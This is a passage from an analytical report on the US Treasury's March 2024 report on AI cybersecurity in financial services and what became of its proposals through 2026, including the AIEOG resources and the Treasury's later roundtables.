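The Treasury had good reasons for this restraint, since Biden had asked for best practices and most of the rules belong to agencies that the Treasury does not control. But the result was lopsided, because the Treasury published the industry's satisfaction with the rules and its proposals for future ones without judging either. A hurried reader could easily mistake the industry's view for the government's. The industry also had less to ask for than its paper implies, because the regulators' existing approach, as the Treasury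 summarised it, already avoided rules for particular technologies and matched controls to the level of risk.

### How Conklin explained the findings

Conklin presented the findings on 18 April 2024 at an event with the FSSCC's leaders, where he concentrated on small banks. According to CyberScoop's *Treasury official*, he said the sector had done "very well" at narrowing the cybersecurity gap between large and small banks, but that small banks still had "growth to do" in using AI for defence. He said he had seen a "significant reduction" in fraud at some of the largest institutions, but gave no figure. He added that several core providers had joined the discussions about how to help.

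He thought nutrition labels would be "really significant" for small institutions, because they depend on data from other companies. Deborah Guild, the FSSCC's chair and head of technology and security at PNC, was less enthusiastic. She conceded that not everybody would care about the labels, but wanted to know when a model had "stopped being trained". The Treasury's description of a label does not include that date.

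Conklin also said the labels would help small banks reach "the level of explainability that's going to be required of them". Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a system's output. The report contains no such requirement, and the Treasury had no power to create one. CyberScoop quoted him as attributing the requirement to "the Regulatory Oversight Committee", which the reporter identified as an international body of market regulators. He may have meant the agencies that supervise banks.

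He made a similar leap when he described the partnership with industry. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking sector, regulators announce joint effort to address AI risks* (2024), he said that the two sides had identified challenges in the past but "did not materially address these challenges together in a regulatory manner", and that this was "no longer the case". But the report his department had published three weeks earlier excluded questions of financial regulation.

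## What became of the report and its proposals, 2024 to 2026

Less than three months after releasing the March report, the Treasury began gathering evidence on AI in finance again, this time from the public. On 12 June 2024 it published its *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a public notice that gave anyone 60 days to send written answers to a set of questions. The questions went well beyond security, to decisions about credit and insurance and the effects of AI on customers.

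### Open comments instead of invited interviews

For the March report, U.S. Treasury officials chose whom to talk to, could ask follow-up questions, and kept individual statements anonymous. In June, the Treasury invited comments from anyone, but warned that it would generally post all of them online, including names, and told people to leave out confidential information.

Outsiders can therefore check who wrote what, but respondents are less candid as a result. An open call also favours organisations with enough people to write a formal response, and small banks have few staff to spare.

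Conklin may have had this in mind on 11 June, when he urged small banks to respond. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he told bankers who did not want to write their own response to join the American Bankers Association's work on AI instead. The advice was practical, but any small bank that took it would have reached the Treasury through a trade association, much as in 2023.

The Treasury received 103 letters. Jensen and Laxton (2024) summarised the responses that December in *Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. They listed the senders as financial firms, consumer advocacy groups, technology providers, financial technology companies, trade associations and consultancies, but did not give the number from each group. They also called people who had given their views directly to Treasury staff "respondents", so some of the evidence was again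 private.

In September 2024 the Treasury also held a roundtable on AI in insurance with insurers, consumer groups, state regulators and academics. The 2023 interviews had included few or no insurers or consumer groups.

### The December 2024 report

In Treasury's other 2024 report on AI, Jensen and Laxton left cybersecurity and financial stability largely to other publications, including the March report. They covered much of what the March report had excluded: discrimination in lending, consumer protection, data privacy, and the different treatment of banks and their less closely supervised competitors. They also discussed the danger of too many firms relying on a few AI suppliers, and the use of AI against money laundering.

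It is much easier to tell who was responsible for the December report than for the March one. The Treasury's Office of Financial Institutions led the work. An acknowledgements page names eight people, from Acting Assistant Secretary Laurie Schaffer to a research fellow. Liang Jensen and Casey Laxton, both senior policy advisers, were the lead authors. Conklin's old office, OCCIP, was one of eight units that collaborated.

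Some of the evidence still came from organizations that the Treasury had interviewed in 2023. Respondents cited an IBM survey in which 78 percent of financial institutions were using generative AI for at least one purpose, and an Institute of International Finance survey in which 86 percent of firms expected it to increase the number of models they run. Only 8 percent in IBM's survey were taking a systematic approach across the whole business, so the 78 percent is not as sharp a break as it sounds from the caution that firms had described in the 2023 interviews.

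The letters showed less agreement about regulation than the Treasury's March report, which had described unanimous satisfaction with the existing rules. Respondents largely supported existing law, but they disagreed about whether it protected consumers' data well enough, and some wanted regulators to require models whose decisions a lender can explain. The difference is partly because the Treasury asked about consumer protection this time. Even so, the letters support the suspicion that the earlier unanimity was partly due to whom the Treasury had consulted.

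The Treasury was also more willing to take a position than in March, when it had offered only to "facilitate conversations" with core providers. It repeated a call from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. The council had asked Congress to ensure that regulators have adequate powers to examine the outside companies that serve financial firms, which include core providers.

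### A revoked order and new officials

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. This had little direct effect on the March report, because the Treasury had delivered it almost ten months earlier and it contained no binding rules to withdraw. The report remains on the Treasury's website.

The revocation ended the continuing duties in Biden's order, including the Treasury's yearly assessment of AI risks for the Secretary of Homeland Security. It did not formally cancel the report's ten next steps, because Biden had never ordered them. They had always depended on the Treasury's willingness to carry them out, and the Treasury now had new officials with a different policy. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Treasury has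 since presented some of its work with banks as a way of carrying out that order.

By February 2026, two different officials held the posts that Conklin had probably held at the same time. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* names Cory Wilson as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, the official in charge of OCCIP. Its *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* names Paras Malik as Chief AI Officer, a job he still had in May. Neither announcement mentions Conklin, and it is unclear when he left.

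### The six resources of 2026

The largest follow-up came from the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG), a partnership between the regulators' FBIIC and the industry's FSSCC. On 18 February 2026 (date from Mcarthur, 2026, *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*), the Treasury announced that the group had finished its work and that six resources would follow that month. The Treasury presented the resources as support for the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

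The first two came out the next day. One is a lexicon of AI terms. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the lexicon is optional, and regulators will not use it to interpret rules or contracts.

The other, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, adapts the NIST framework to finance. It contains 230 control objectives, each a result that a firm's safeguards should achieve. A firm first fills in a questionnaire to establish its stage of AI adoption, then looks up the objectives for that stage in a matrix, with a guidebook and a reference guide to help. A small bank that has barely started can therefore ignore objectives meant for a bank that uses AI throughout its business.

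The framework creates no legal obligations, although American Banker described it as "mandating" some measures, such as checks on vendors' handling of data. But in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen expected both documents to become reference points in bank examinations, audits and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts them. Debevoise had made a similar prediction about the March 2024 report.

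The remaining four resources missed their February deadline. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) announced them on 26 March: two papers on attacks against identity checks, one on explainability and one on fraud. The Treasury had also listed data practices among the group's subjects, but none of the six resources is a separate paper on data.

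The American Bankers Association co-wrote the fraud and identity papers. It led the identity work with the Better Identity Coalition, a group that campaigns for stronger digital identity and includes financial institutions among its members. More than 130 experts contributed to the two identity papers, according to the coalition's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*.

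One of the identity papers contains 20 recommendations to policymakers. In 2024 the Treasury printed the industry's requests in an annex but declined to take them up. By 2026 such requests were part of a series the Treasury itself had announced. This gives them more official standing but does not commit any regulator to act on them.

### Did the AIEOG come from the March 2024 report?

Published accounts differ on the group's origin. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) traced it to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. But in December 2024, Jensen and Laxton wrote that the Treasury was working with the FBIIC and the FSSCC to set up an "AI Executive Steering Group" and deal with problems identified in the March report. The Better Identity Coalition said its own work took 18 months. Since the papers were released in March 2026, that work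 began around September 2024, about ten months before the Action Plan.

The AIEOG is very likely the planned steering group under a slightly different name. Both have the same two partner bodies, and Bill Demchak of PNC, a co-chair of the cloud steering group, was on the AIEOG's executive. Nextgov may have read too much into the Treasury's wording, which was only that the work was "in support of" the plan. Neither of the Treasury's February announcements mentions the March 2024 report or Biden's order.

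The table shows what followed each of the report's ten next steps. "Documented" means a later Treasury publication explicitly refers to the March report. "Probable" means the AIEOG produced the work, so the connection depends on the AIEOG being the planned steering group. "Resemblance" means only the subject matches.

| Next step, March 2024 | What followed | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on a common AI lexicon | AI Lexicon, February 2026 | Probable |
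| 2. Narrow the gap in AI capability between large and small firms | The December 2024 report repeated the aim, and the 2026 framework adjusts to a firm's stage of adoption. No published result of talks with core providers found | Documented for the repeated aim, probable for the framework |
| 3. Share more fraud data and form a Treasury anti-fraud team | Paper on AI-enabled fraud, March 2026. No shared store of fraud data and no record of the team's work found | Probable, for the paper only |
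| 4. Map existing and expected rules with the FBIIC and FSSCC | The December 2024 report surveyed federal, state and foreign rules. No joint map found | Resemblance |
| 5. Extend the NIST framework to finance | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, February 2026 | Probable |
| 6. Explore best practices for tracing data and "nutrition labels" for AI | The December 2024 report recommended more work on labels, and the 2026 framework covers data quality and origin. No finished label found | Documented for labels, probable for data |
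| 7. Study the explainability of opaque models | Paper on explainability, March 2026 | Probable |
| 8. Close gaps in skills and training (the Treasury promised no action of its own) | Nothing found | None |
| 9. Follow and support work on digital identity | Two papers on identity and authentication, March 2026 | Probable |
| 10. Coordinate with other countries | Reports on AI in finance from the OECD (September 2024) and the Financial Stability Board (November 2024), with Treasury contributions | The board's report was already planned in March 2024 |

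The six resources match five of the ten steps. The only firmly documented connections are the Treasury's two explicit references back to the report, on small firms and on labels, and both led to further recommendations. In 2024 the Treasury had proposed that a working group under NIST's AI Safety Institute develop the finance framework, but the AIEOG produced the framework with the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations.

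A match between the March report and the resources is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Banks and their associations had told the Treasury their concerns in 2023, and many of the same organisations later worked on the resources. They might well have chosen fraud, identity and explainability even if nobody had consulted the report again.

The steps that made the most progress were the ones a committee could complete by writing a document. A working group can recommend sharing fraud data and creating a nutrition label, but it cannot make banks hand over information about their customers or make AI companies disclose what they trained their models on.

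The Treasury heard many of the earlier complaints again in the spring of 2026, when it held four roundtables with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), participants at one roundtable described problems with data access, cost and sharing, particularly for smaller firms. Some suggested a "sandbox", a controlled setting where firms could pool data and test AI tools.

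At the cybersecurity roundtable on 27 April, summarised in the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), participants asked for more information sharing on cheque fraud and more legal protection for firms that share customers' details. Several said that vendors may add AI to their products without telling the banks that use them. The Treasury had advised banks in March 2024 to ask vendors about this, but a bank with little bargaining power may not get an answer.

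By then the Treasury had moved from the neutrality of its March 2024 report towards encouraging faster adoption of AI. When the Treasury closed its AI Innovation Series in May, Christina Skinner, its Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, argued that outdated rules make firms reluctant to innovate. In U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), she said this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk".

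### The late-2023 evidence on attacks, seen from 2026

Most financial institutions interviewed in late 2023 named deception and faked identities as the main successful attacks, and these attacks have continued. The Better Identity Coalition wrote that the firms it works with "all report seeing a sharp increase" in attacks using deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. The coalition campaigns on identity, so it would notice these attacks more than others, but three of the six AIEOG resources also concern identity or fraud.

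The interviews are a poorer guide to AI that finds and exploits flaws in software. The Treasury listed this among the ways attackers could use AI, and warned that attackers might move faster than banks could repair their systems. But many participants expected AI's effect on malware to be limited, at least initially, to the less sophisticated kinds, and they gave no date for when that might change.

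Participants at the April 2026 roundtable sounded more worried. They stressed the need to use AI to defend against what the U.S. Treasury called "increasingly sophisticated AI-enabled cyber attacks" by groups operating across borders. The Treasury used similar language in May. In both statements, it did not single out software flaws or say how many attacks had succeeded. Both are short summaries of private meetings, so participants may have discussed the subject in more detail than the Treasury published.

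The bankers' answers in 2023 described attacks that had already happened, so none of this makes them wrong. But a bank deciding in 2026 how quickly to repair its software should give those answers very little weight.
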